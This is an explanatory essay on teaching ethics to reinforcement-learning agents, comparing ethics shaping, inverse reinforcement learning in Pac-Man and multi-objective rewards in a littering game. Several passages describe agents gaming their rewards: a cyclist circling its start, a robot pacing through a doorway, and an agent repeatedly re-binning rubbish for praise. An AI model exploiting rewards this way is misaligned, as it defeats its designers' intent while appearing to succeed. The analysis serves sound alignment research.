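Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations. They used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available.

| Simulation | Task reward | Conduct in the "human" data | Reported effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | 20 for reaching the milk, −1 for any other step | Wander at random, avoid quiet babies, comfort crying ones nearby | Fewer quiet babies hurt, more crying babies comforted, little effect on learning speed |
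| Driving and Avoiding | −20 for a collision, 0.5 for driving straight | Avoid injured cats first, then other cars | Far fewer cats hit, no significant difference in reward or collisions |
| Driving and Rescuing | Similar | Pick up elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic | Many more people rescued, slightly lower reward, little difference in collisions |

In Grab a Milk, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid, and the milk is in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies lie in between, five of them crying. Stepping onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while stepping onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. Neither affects the task reward, so all 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, earn the same amount.

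The human data for this simulation came from simulated people who had no task. They wandered at random and followed each of the two baby rules with probability 0.95. The agent still learned to reach the milk, and it comforted more babies than the wanderers did. Wu and Lin explain that reinforcement learning carries rewards back to earlier steps, so the agent could plan a route past several crying babies, whereas the wanderers responded only to babies next to them. This is an advantage over plain imitation, which would have copied the wandering too.

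In one of the two driving simulations, driving into a cat's position injures it, while in the other, driving through a person's position rescues them. The movements are much the same and the task reward ignores both, so the agent can learn only from the records whether each is good or bad.

But Wu and Lin generated all of those records using rules they had written themselves, without data from real people. The simulations therefore show that an agent can learn a rule from data that mostly obey it, even when the data come from another task. They provide no evidence that real people mostly obey such rules. Wu and Lin also report the best performance they found across different learning rates, discount factors and values of cₙ and cₚ. Anyone using the method on a real robot would also need to choose the weights cₙ and cₚ, and the task reward can't guide that choice because it doesn't reflect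 how the agent treats the babies.

### Why an ethical bonus gives up a guarantee

Wu and Lin describe reward shaping as a way to speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards along the way. These rewards can backfire, as with the robot that could earn points for ever by pacing through a doorway. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

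Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason becomes clear on adding up the extra rewards, with discounting, along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

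[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Without discounting, the task must end in a state with a potential of 0. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

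This guarantee helps a designer who wants to speed up learning, but not one whose task reward favours the wrong conduct. Suppose a robot can reach the milk in two steps by going over a quiet baby or in four by going around it. As in Grab a Milk, the last step earns 20 points and every other step loses 1. Rewards are not discounted. The designer could give the baby's square a potential of −10 and every other square 0, or deduct 10 points for stepping onto the baby.

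| Route | Task reward only | With the potential | With the plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the baby | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Around the baby | 17 | 17 | 17 |

With the potential, the robot loses 10 points when it steps onto the baby and gets them back when it steps off, so going over the baby remains the better route. The plain penalty works because the robot never gets the points back. If the robot's state recorded the injury, and every state with an injured baby had a potential of −10, the robot would still get the points back, but only at the end of the task.

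An ethical reward meant to change which conduct is optimal therefore cannot have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the designer has to give up the guarantee. This is true even when some of the shortest routes to the milk avoid every quiet baby. A potential can't favour those routes, because all the routes that were optimal before remain optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different Q-values. At most, then, the robot would tend to avoid stepping on babies at first, and this tendency would fade with experience.

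The bonus in ethics shaping, H, lacks the safe form because it depends on the current state, the action and the agent's own policy, rather than on a difference between potentials. If a robot walks over a quiet baby and returns to where it started, it receives a penalty that is never offset, whereas potential-based rewards would cancel out around the loop. H also isn't a fixed reward function, since it changes during training. The same step can bring a large penalty early on and none later, once the agent takes it no more often than the human policy recommends. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee what the agent will eventually learn, and whether it learns the right conduct depends on the records.

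### Is the majority right?

Wu and Lin defend the use of ordinary human data mainly on the grounds that records of everyday behaviour are plentiful and easy to collect. Like Riedl, they doubt that anyone could list every ethical rule, and they add that rules written in advance may not fit new circumstances. They limit their claim to guidelines that nearly everyone follows whatever they are doing, such as helping the injured, and they ask for data from people with many different goals so that the peculiarities of any one goal average out. They also expect ethical decisions to become clearer as more data are collected.

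The formula supports part of this defence. Because it exaggerates majorities, it filters out misconduct by a minority, so an agent trained on mostly decent people could behave better than the average person among them.

The philosophical objection is that what people commonly do is not necessarily right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, accuse many AI designers of the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what people ought to do solely from what they do. For example, "few people are honest" does not imply "dishonesty is ethical". Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would make the argument valid, but they reject that premise because most people cheat a little. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and suggest it might have learned to jostle on a crowded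 New York street. Its designers got good behaviour by choosing well-behaved pedestrians, so they had already made an ethical judgement.

Customs are a partial exception. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) discusses drivers who join a busy road without waiting for a gap. This is wrong in some countries, but can be acceptable in others because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. In those countries, common practice helps determine what is considerate, though a principle still has to explain why drivers' expectations matter. Ethics shaping seems best suited to customs like this.

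Speeding is a harder case. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43 per cent of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024. If the agent can only keep to the limit or exceed it, and the records come from 100 typical drivers, the 57 who obey the limit outnumber the 43 who don't, and the agent learns to keep to it. In 2018, however, the share of speeders was 51 per cent, as Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025) reports. With 51 speeders and 49 others, the formula gives keeping to the limit a probability of about 0.3 per cent. If τₙ were 1 per cent, the agent would be penalised for obeying the law.

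The result can also depend on how the designer describes the situation. *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT*, from Business Motoring, puts speeding at 70 per cent on 30 mph roads at 5 a.m. in 2024, so an agent whose state included the time of day could learn to speed before dawn. Dividing the actions more finely could have the same effect. If the 57 law-abiding drivers were split 30 to 27 between two speed bands while all 43 speeders fell into one, speeding would become the most common action.

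More data would only make the agent more confident, since the formula turns any lead into near certainty. More varied goals wouldn't help much either, because people hurry whether they are going to work or to the shops. This is a proxy failure, in which the reward uses the majority's conduct as a measure of good conduct and the two differ on an ordinary road. Drivers themselves don't seem to treat their habits as a standard. Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit* reports a poll in which 86 per cent of drivers supported measures against excessive speeding.

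A majority can be wrong about more serious things than speeding. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that in parts of Europe most people hold views hostile to Roma, which a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements could inherit. It adds that societies revise their ethics through disagreement, as they did over slavery. Wu and Lin allow for change by suggesting that the program keep a queue of records for each state and update the human policy as new records arrive. The agent would then follow a new norm once most people had adopted it, but until then it could be penalised for acting as the reformers do.

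### An emergency nobody recorded

A rare emergency causes a different problem, which is a generalisation failure in the terms of the first section. Suppose someone collapses in front of a robot that has four possible actions, and the data contain no such event. All four Δ values are 0, so the human policy gives each action a probability of 25 per cent. That lies between the low threshold, which is close to 0, and the high one, so H is 0 and only the task reward remains. The robot carries on with its errand unless stopping would save time. Passing an injured person is one of the two failures Wu and Lin use to introduce the problem.

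A few records may not be much better than none. With four possible actions, one record gives the recorded action a probability of 86 per cent, and two matching records raise it to 99 per cent. If the only two people recorded in this situation walked on, the program would reward walking on and could penalise stopping to help. The assumption that most people are decent offers little protection here, because two people may not be typical.

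The robot might also fail to recognise the emergency as a new situation. In Grab a Milk, the state is just the robot's position. That works because the babies never move, but a person who collapsed on a busy path would be lying on a square that everyone in the records had walked straight across. The program would apply those records from ordinary days to the emergency. The driving simulations avoid this error by including the distance to the nearest cat in the state, but this required a designer to anticipate that cats would matter.

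A related method relies on a chosen standard instead of the majority. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) describe affinity-based reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a "virtue prior", a policy π₀ that gives the probability that a virtuous agent would take each action. Training maximises E[R] − λL, where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of π₀, and λ sets the weight of that difference. In a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, raising λ made the agent take the virtuous action more often, until it approached the frequency in π₀. A designer could use such a prior to forbid speeding at 5 a.m., however many drivers do it. But Ghasemi and Crowley note that the test was highly simplified and that a suitable prior is hard to construct for complex problems. To cover the collapsed pedestrian, someone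 would have to anticipate the case or find a principle that includes it, and ethics shaping was meant to avoid that work.

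## Pac-Man learning from demonstrations not to eat ghosts

Ethics shaping compares actions state by state, so it offers no guidance in a situation that nobody recorded. A learner might do better if it could infer people's goals, because a goal still applies when circumstances change. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function that would explain examples of a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a given reward function to a good policy.

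Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used this method to train a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They later published a version under a bolder title, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). The rule against eating ghosts stands in for a social norm, though eating a cartoon ghost isn't itself wrong. It is a useful test because the game awards points for breaking the rule.

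### Learning a reward from play

The player steers Pac-Man through a maze of 97 dots while ghosts chase him. Each dot earns 10 points, and eating them all wins the game and earns another 500. Running into a ghost loses the game and deducts 500 points, and every step deducts 1. When Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two capsules, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames. They move at half speed, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is about 2,170 if he eats ghosts and 1,370 if he doesn't, so obeying the norm can lower a perfect player's score by 800 points.

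Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations by computer, though they would have preferred to collect them from people. They trained a policy on the game's rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and recorded it playing 100 games. To imitate human error, they had the policy make a random move 3 per cent of the time.

The learner then had to find a reward function behind this play. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of four features, namely the number of dots eaten, whether Pac-Man had won, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether Pac-Man had lost:

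R = w₁(dots) + w₂(win) + w₃(ghosts eaten) + w₄(loss)

Under this assumption, a policy's expected return depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later events discounted. If μ(π) lists these four averages for policy π, then J(π) = w · μ(π), the sum of each average multiplied by its weight. The algorithm estimates the averages from the demonstrations and searches for weights whose optimal policy produces similar averages. It generates several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one by looking at the behaviour each set produces.

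As a check, the researchers also ran the algorithm on ordinary games, in which the player ate ghosts for points. The table gives the learned weights in thousandths. Only their relative sizes affect which policy is optimal.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight from ordinary play | Weight from play that avoids ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Winning | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
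| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing to an unscared ghost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The largest penalty, −970.59, is for eating a scared ghost, and the penalty for running into a dangerous one is −234.34. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) later summarises these results in a way that is easy to misread, because it lists the game's points with losing before ghost-eating but gives the learned weights in the original order. It also makes the weight for winning ten times too large.

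The algorithm detected the norm under favourable conditions. The researchers had built the penalty into the demonstrations, much as Wu and Lin wrote the rules behind their records. They also included the number of ghosts eaten among the four quantities the algorithm could weight, so to learn the norm it only had to find the sign and size of one weight. If the demonstrators had also left the last dot in each corner for someone else, no combination of the four weights could have expressed that habit.

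### Two policies and an orchestrator

Reinforcement learning on the learned reward produced a constraint policy, π_C. Over 100 games it averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The researchers trained another policy, π_R, on the game's ordinary points. It averaged 1,675.86 and reached 2,144 in its best game.

Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for combining the constraint policy with the reward-maximizing policy instead of using it alone. People may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring points, and demonstrations may not cover the whole environment. An agent that mixes the two policies might also find better solutions than its demonstrators did.

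A third program, the orchestrator, chooses which policy makes each move. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options after seeing a description of the situation, and learns which option pays best in which situation. Here the options are the two policies, and apart from a constant the description contains only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For each policy the orchestrator keeps an estimate of the payoff and a measure of its uncertainty. At every step it draws a random value from each estimate and follows the policy with the higher draw, so it still tries a policy it knows little about. After the move, it updates its estimate using the payoff

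λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)]

where r_C and r_R are the immediate rewards under the learned reward function and the game's own. V_C and V_R are the returns the two policies would expect from the new state s′. The user sets λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the orchestrator always follows the game policy, and at 1 it always follows the constraint policy.

Behaviour changed abruptly between these extremes. The agent ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none with λ above 0.22. At moderate values, the orchestrator learned to follow the game policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared and the agent could break the norm by eating it, and then switch back.

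A rough calculation explains the tipping point. Before combining the rewards, the researchers rescaled the learned weights to about the same overall size as the game's points, which makes the penalty for eating a ghost about 930. If only immediate rewards count, the 200 points for eating a ghost cancel out the penalty when 200(1 − λ) = 930λ, or at a λ of about 0.18. The reported tipping point is slightly higher, presumably because the orchestrator also counts the value of later states.

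The same calculation shows that the effect of λ depends on the scale of the learned weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten would leave the constraint policy unchanged but move the break-even point to about 0.02. A setting of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that the norm counts for 22 per cent of the decision. Someone using the system would have to find a suitable value by watching what the agent does.

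Noothigattu and colleagues kept the two policies separate so that an observer could see which one chose each move, though not why it chose that move. They could instead have added the two rewards together and trained a single policy, or mixed the two kinds of demonstration before inferring a reward. The experiment hardly tests the case they designed the orchestrator for, in which demonstrators know what to avoid but score badly, because the constraint policy alone scored 93 per cent of the maximum possible without eating ghosts.

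### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In the check on ordinary play, the learned weights made eating a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, whereas in the game winning is worth two and a half times as much as eating a ghost. Yet Noothigattu and colleagues report that the two sets of weights lead to almost equivalent optimal policies. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of these functions gives zero for everything. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under that reward, so it always fits the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This eliminates the all-zero reward, but the chosen reward may still not be the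 one the demonstrator had in mind.

In a maze with four squares, Pac-Man can go from the start to the exit through a passage containing a dot or through a square containing a scared ghost. Pac-Man can also stay put. Every demonstrator takes the passage. They may want to spare the ghost, which would fit rewards of 10 points for the exit and −20 for eating the ghost. They may instead want the dot, which would fit rewards of 10 points for the exit, 5 for the dot and nothing for the ghost.

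| Route | "Spare the ghost" | "Fetch the dot" | All-zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the passage | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Through the ghost | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards make the passage an optimal route. If a wall blocks the passage, an agent that learned to spare the ghost stays at the start, because staying earns 0 and leaving would earn −10. An agent that learned to fetch the dot eats the ghost on its way to the exit and earns 10. If the demonstrators meant to spare the ghost, the second agent's behaviour is goal misgeneralisation.

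The real Pac-Man weights contain a similar hidden disagreement between the demonstrator and the learner. Suppose that Pac-Man can reach the remaining dots only by eating one scared ghost, and will otherwise lose. Under the reward that produced the demonstrations, eating the ghost loses 800 points (the penalty of 1,000 less the game's reward of 200), but winning is worth 1,000 more than losing, so the demonstrator should eat it. Under the learned weights, eating the ghost and winning is worth at most −640, even if all 97 dots remain, while refusing and losing is worth −234. The learner should therefore refuse, an error that happens to favour the norm against eating ghosts.

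Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proposes judging it by the intended use, and tolerating it if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who only wants an agent for the open maze can ignore the difference between sparing ghosts and fetching dots. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish imitating someone from finding out what the person wants. Only the second aim requires the inferred preferences to be the person's real ones. Teaching ethics seems to belong with the second aim, because the agent should keep to the norm after the maze changes.

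Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely what demonstrations leave ambiguous about the reward. They often assume that demonstrators usually choose the best action and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so that mistakes also give information about the reward. In the four-square maze, people who want to spare the ghost would stay at the start more often than they ate it, while people who want the dot would eat the ghost more often than they stayed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, even under this assumption, demonstrations from one environment can't rule out changes to the reward in situations that never arise, or the addition of potential-based shaping. The shaping terms cancel in the original environment, but they may not cancel if the learner has attached them to states and actions and an action later leads somewhere new.

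More varied demonstrations can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that it is enough to observe an agent pursuing the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm for choosing the environments. It first requests demonstrations in every available environment in turn, then requests more where the remaining uncertainty about the reward most affects which behaviour is best. It learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

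In the small maze, a demonstration with the passage blocked would settle the question. Villin and colleagues have in mind environments that are easy to change, for example by altering the friction of an object that a robot handles or the road conditions in a driving simulator. Ethical learning needs demonstrations in situations that someone must first anticipate and that are harder to stage, such as a customer collapsing in the pharmacy queue.

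### Demonstrators who make systematic mistakes

The Pac-Man demonstrator's errors were purely random, whereas people err in consistent ways. They procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this creates an ambiguity that new environments can't resolve. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs produce the same policy. A player who never eats ghosts could be any of these:

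- someone who dislikes eating ghosts and plans well
- someone who loves eating ghosts and plans so perversely that every choice works against that wish
- someone who wants nothing and plays this way regardless
- someone who gets a point for making exactly the moves they make, and never looks further ahead than the next move

A blocked passage doesn't help here. Whatever the player does next, each account can be adjusted to fit it.

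Choosing the simplest account of the player's behaviour does not separate the sensible player from the perverse ghost-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the accounts in which the player wants nothing or is rewarded for each actual move are among the simplest, because a program can construct them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. The perverse ghost-lover takes only slightly more to describe than the sensible player, since the program just reverses both the reward and the planner. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture, but the problem of separating the sensible player from the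 perverse one does not depend on it.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner can't get these beliefs from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they routinely judge one another's motives and often agree.

How much this matters in practice depends on how wrong the assumptions are. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of the demonstrator yields a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can ruin the inference. They note, for example, that most algorithms assume people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although behavioural research suggests they don't. Villin and colleagues find that if the demonstrator departs from their model, the additional error is proportional to how far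 the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. This is reassuring only if the demonstrator is close to optimal, which is itself an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

Assuming that demonstrators are nearly rational is safe for ghosts, because a player who goes 100 games without eating any is clearly not trying to eat them. The assumption is less safe for speeding, because many British drivers exceed the limit even though most support measures against excessive speeding. A learner that treats these drivers as nearly rational would infer that they value driving fast more than keeping to the limit. If it allowed for weakness of will, it might infer from the same recordings that they value the limit but fail to keep to it.

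### Promises and other norms that depend on the past

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise the idea that inverse reinforcement learning could guarantee ethical AI. One of their objections is that a reward based only on the present state and action can't capture norms that depend on earlier events. Such a reward couldn't stop the robot pacing through a doorway for the same reason.

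Whether Pac-Man can safely touch a ghost depends on whether it ate a capsule within the last 40 frames. The learner can handle this rule because the state records that the ghosts are scared, but the state doesn't record promises. Suppose that in half of the demonstrations the player has promised to spare the ghosts and does so, and in the other half the player has made no promise and eats them. The learner sees opposite actions on identical boards, and it has only one weight for eating a ghost. If the weight is positive enough for the agent to eat ghosts, the agent breaks every promise, and if it is negative enough to stop the agent, the agent passes up ghosts it was free to eat. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't record the promise either.

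One reply is to add memory by including in the state whether the player has made a promise, much as Quixote included the robot's place in the story, and adding a feature that counts ghosts eaten in breach of it. But each addition enlarges the learning problem, and ten yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a state can in principle encode the entire history. The agent would then almost never encounter the same state twice. The designer therefore has to select the events that matter, such as promises, debts and warnings, which requires much of the moral knowledge that the demonstrations were supposed to provide.

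Arnold and colleagues favour a hybrid system that represents norms explicitly, because they consider explicit norms necessary for basic social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines. A Pac-Man program could store the rule "after promising to spare the ghosts, do not eat them" and block any move that breaks it. If someone asked why it had turned back, it could cite the rule. But someone has to write the rule, or at least tell the program what a promise is, and the rule will need exceptions. Knoks and Slavkovik use a standard philosophical example, in which a person rightly breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child.

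A program that follows explicit rules still needs memory, because it can't apply the rule about promises unless it remembers them. Designers have to choose whether the norm itself comes from a person or from examples. Explicit rules seem better suited to promises, which people can state easily, and demonstrations to habits such as how much room to leave a stranger, which most people would struggle to put into numbers.

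### Does the learned reward mix ethics with the game?

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that describing the behaviour of agents like Pac-Man as moral requires a distinct moral reward, and they found none in this system. In their view, the constraint reward mixes the game's rewards with intended moral penalties, so it represents neither morality nor the agent's self-interest. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the policy or its behaviour moral.

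The learned weights support the claim that the constraint reward mixes not eating ghosts with playing to win. It penalises eating ghosts, but it also rewards eating dots and winning, and penalises losing. This was inevitable because the demonstrator was trying to win without eating ghosts, and the algorithm fitted a single reward to all of the demonstrator's behaviour.

As calculated above, under the learned weights the agent should lose the game rather than eat a ghost, but only because the maze is small. Each dot is worth 2.84, so if about 240 or more dots remained, eating a ghost in order to win would earn more reward than losing. The blend therefore makes the strength of the prohibition depend on the number of dots in the maze, which has nothing to do with ghosts.

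Subtracting the game's points, which the designers know, from the learned reward does not reliably isolate the moral part. If the algorithm had recovered the demonstrator's reward exactly, subtraction would leave −1,000 for eating a ghost and zero for everything else. Multiplying the actual weights by 3.52 makes a dot worth 10 points, as in the game, but subtraction then leaves −3,618 for eating a ghost, −325 for losing and −306 for winning. The penalty for winning is clearly a product of the method. Scaling the weights to match the game's points for another event, such as winning, would leave different remainders.

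The further conclusion, that nobody can classify the agent's behaviour as moral, seems too strong. Noothigattu and colleagues stipulated a norm and counted ghosts eaten, and this count doesn't depend on the learned reward. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves accept that when designers stipulate a set of norms as moral, it is natural to call behaviour moral if it complies with them. By that standard, an agent that eats 0.03 ghosts per game does well. But the count evaluates the agent only in the maze used for testing. To predict what the agent would do in a larger maze, a designer has to look at the reward, and the blend is a defect for that purpose.

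A designer could avoid much of the problem by giving the learner the game's point values in advance and asking it to infer only what else the demonstrator cared about. The known point values would fix the scale of the rewards, and the norm would have its own reward.

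## A littering game with separate rewards for the task and for ethics

The Pac-Man learner mixed ethics with the game because it had to infer both from the same demonstrations. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) write one reward for the task and another for ethics, then calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs. They don't use examples of human conduct. They argue that learning from watching people may align an agent with human habits without making it ethical, and leaves it with no explicit norms to reason about. They consider this a serious defect when an agent must never break a norm, as when a robot sent to buy something must not steal it. The drawback of their method is that someone has to write the ethics down.

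### Turning civility into points

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value as a set of norms and a score for actions. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The scores run from −1, for acts that strongly go against the value, to 1, for acts that strongly promote it. The definition includes scores because some acts, such as charity, are good but not obligatory. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, and norms alone would not distinguish them from idleness.

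The reward is −1 for each breach of a norm and the act's score for each praiseworthy act. Everything else gets 0, including acts that are blameworthy but permitted.

The example is civility, simulated in the Public Civility Game. Two agents start side by side on a small grid and walk to separate goals. The agent on the left is the learner, and rubbish blocks its path. The learner can push the rubbish aside, possibly into its neighbour, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The neighbour walks straight ahead, but has a 50 per cent chance of standing still on the first step. Civility here consists of one norm, against hitting the neighbour with rubbish, and one praiseworthy act, putting the rubbish in a bin. The learner is also permitted to leave the rubbish where it hits nobody.

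The clearest figures come from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper on the same game. The task reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step. The ethical reward is 10 for binning the rubbish and −10 for hitting the neighbour, and γ is 0.7. Three policies matter:

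| Policy | Conduct | Task return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the rubbish aside, whoever is there | 4.67 | −5 |
| Regimented | Never hits the neighbour, but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Ethical | Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 |

One can work out the agent's behaviour from these figures. A task return of 4.67 means that it reaches the goal on its fourth move, since −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67, and 0.59 means that it arrives on its sixth. An ethical return of −5 fits a throw on the first move that hits the neighbour half the time. The regimented policy's figures fit an agent that leaves the rubbish lying in half the games, arriving on its fifth move, and bins it in the other half, arriving on its sixth. The unethical and regimented agents therefore both litter.

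### How large the weight has to be

The agent learns from a single combined reward,

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where R₀ is the task reward, R_N the penalties for breaking norms, R_E the reward for praiseworthy acts, and w the ethical weight. A policy's total return is then its task return plus w times its ethical return.

| Weight w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | The agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
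| 0.3 | 3.17 | 1.79 | 1.31 | throw the rubbish, hitting the neighbour half the time |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.03 | spare the neighbour but litter in half the games |
| 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.282 | 2.294 | always use the bin |

At a weight of 0.6, the penalty is large enough to protect the neighbour, but the praise for using the bin is too small to make up for the extra move. The regimented and ethical policies have equal value when 1.43 + 1.2w = 0.59 + 2.4w, or w = 0.7. Above that weight, only the ethical policy is optimal.

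To find this threshold in general, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. It picks out the two with the highest ethical returns. If V₀\* and Vₑ\* are the task and ethical returns of the ethical policy, and V₀′ and Vₑ′ those of the runner-up, the weight must satisfy

w > (V₀′ − V₀\*) / (Vₑ\* − Vₑ′)

The numerator is the task reward the agent gives up by behaving ethically, and the denominator is the ethical reward it gains. The other policies can be ignored because the runner-up is the last one the ethical policy overtakes as w grows. On a graph of total return against w, each policy is a straight line whose slope is its ethical return, so steeper lines eventually overtake flatter ones.

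Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a large enough weight on the ethical reward always exists. A finite world has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Each unethical one has a lower ethical return than the ethical policy, so a large enough weight gives it a lower total return too. The largest of the weights needed works for all of them. If several policies are equally ethical, the one with the highest task return has the highest total return.

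They then trained an agent by Q-learning with w at 0.71. It learned to use the bin, and its returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 rounds. They chose a weight just above the minimum to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. But at that weight, binning scores only 0.012 points more than littering, so a learner with slightly wrong estimates could easily litter. A weight of 2 would give the same optimal policy and widen the gap to about 1.6 points.

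The threshold also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. In the 2022 paper these are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, and the required weight rises to 7. The section on training still gives a weight of 0.71, presumably left over from the earlier version. According to the paper's table, throwing the rubbish is optimal at that weight. Even so, calculating the weight improves on the Pac-Man orchestrator, whose users had to find a suitable setting by watching the agent's behaviour.

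### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires that a single policy can maximise both parts of the ethical reward, breaking no norm and earning as much praise as any policy can. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this to the philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can". If no such policy exists, a larger ethical weight w can lead the agent to behave worse. Suppose the agent could bin two pieces of rubbish only by hitting the neighbour once. Ignoring discounting, this earns 20 − 10 = 10 ethical points, while leaving both the rubbish and the neighbour alone earns 0, so raising w increases the incentive to hit the neighbour.

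They also leave out moral dilemmas, in which norms contradict each other, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That seems reasonable for true dilemmas, but hitting someone in order to tidy up is not a true dilemma.

The definition of ethical conduct is also a difficulty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced scores to account for acts that are good but not obligatory, yet they count a policy as ethical only if it earns the maximum praise. They class the regimented agent as unethical even though it breaks no norm. They acknowledge that the definition seems too restrictive but defend it as necessary for the guarantee.

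Maximising praise can also have odd results. If the agent could tip the rubbish out of the bin and put it back, it would earn 10 points each time, and no norm in the game forbids this. With a large enough weight on the ethical reward, the agent would never go to work. This is the same proxy failure as the robot in the doorway, but here the behaviour fits the formal definition of an ethical policy, so a method guaranteed to produce an ethical policy would produce it.

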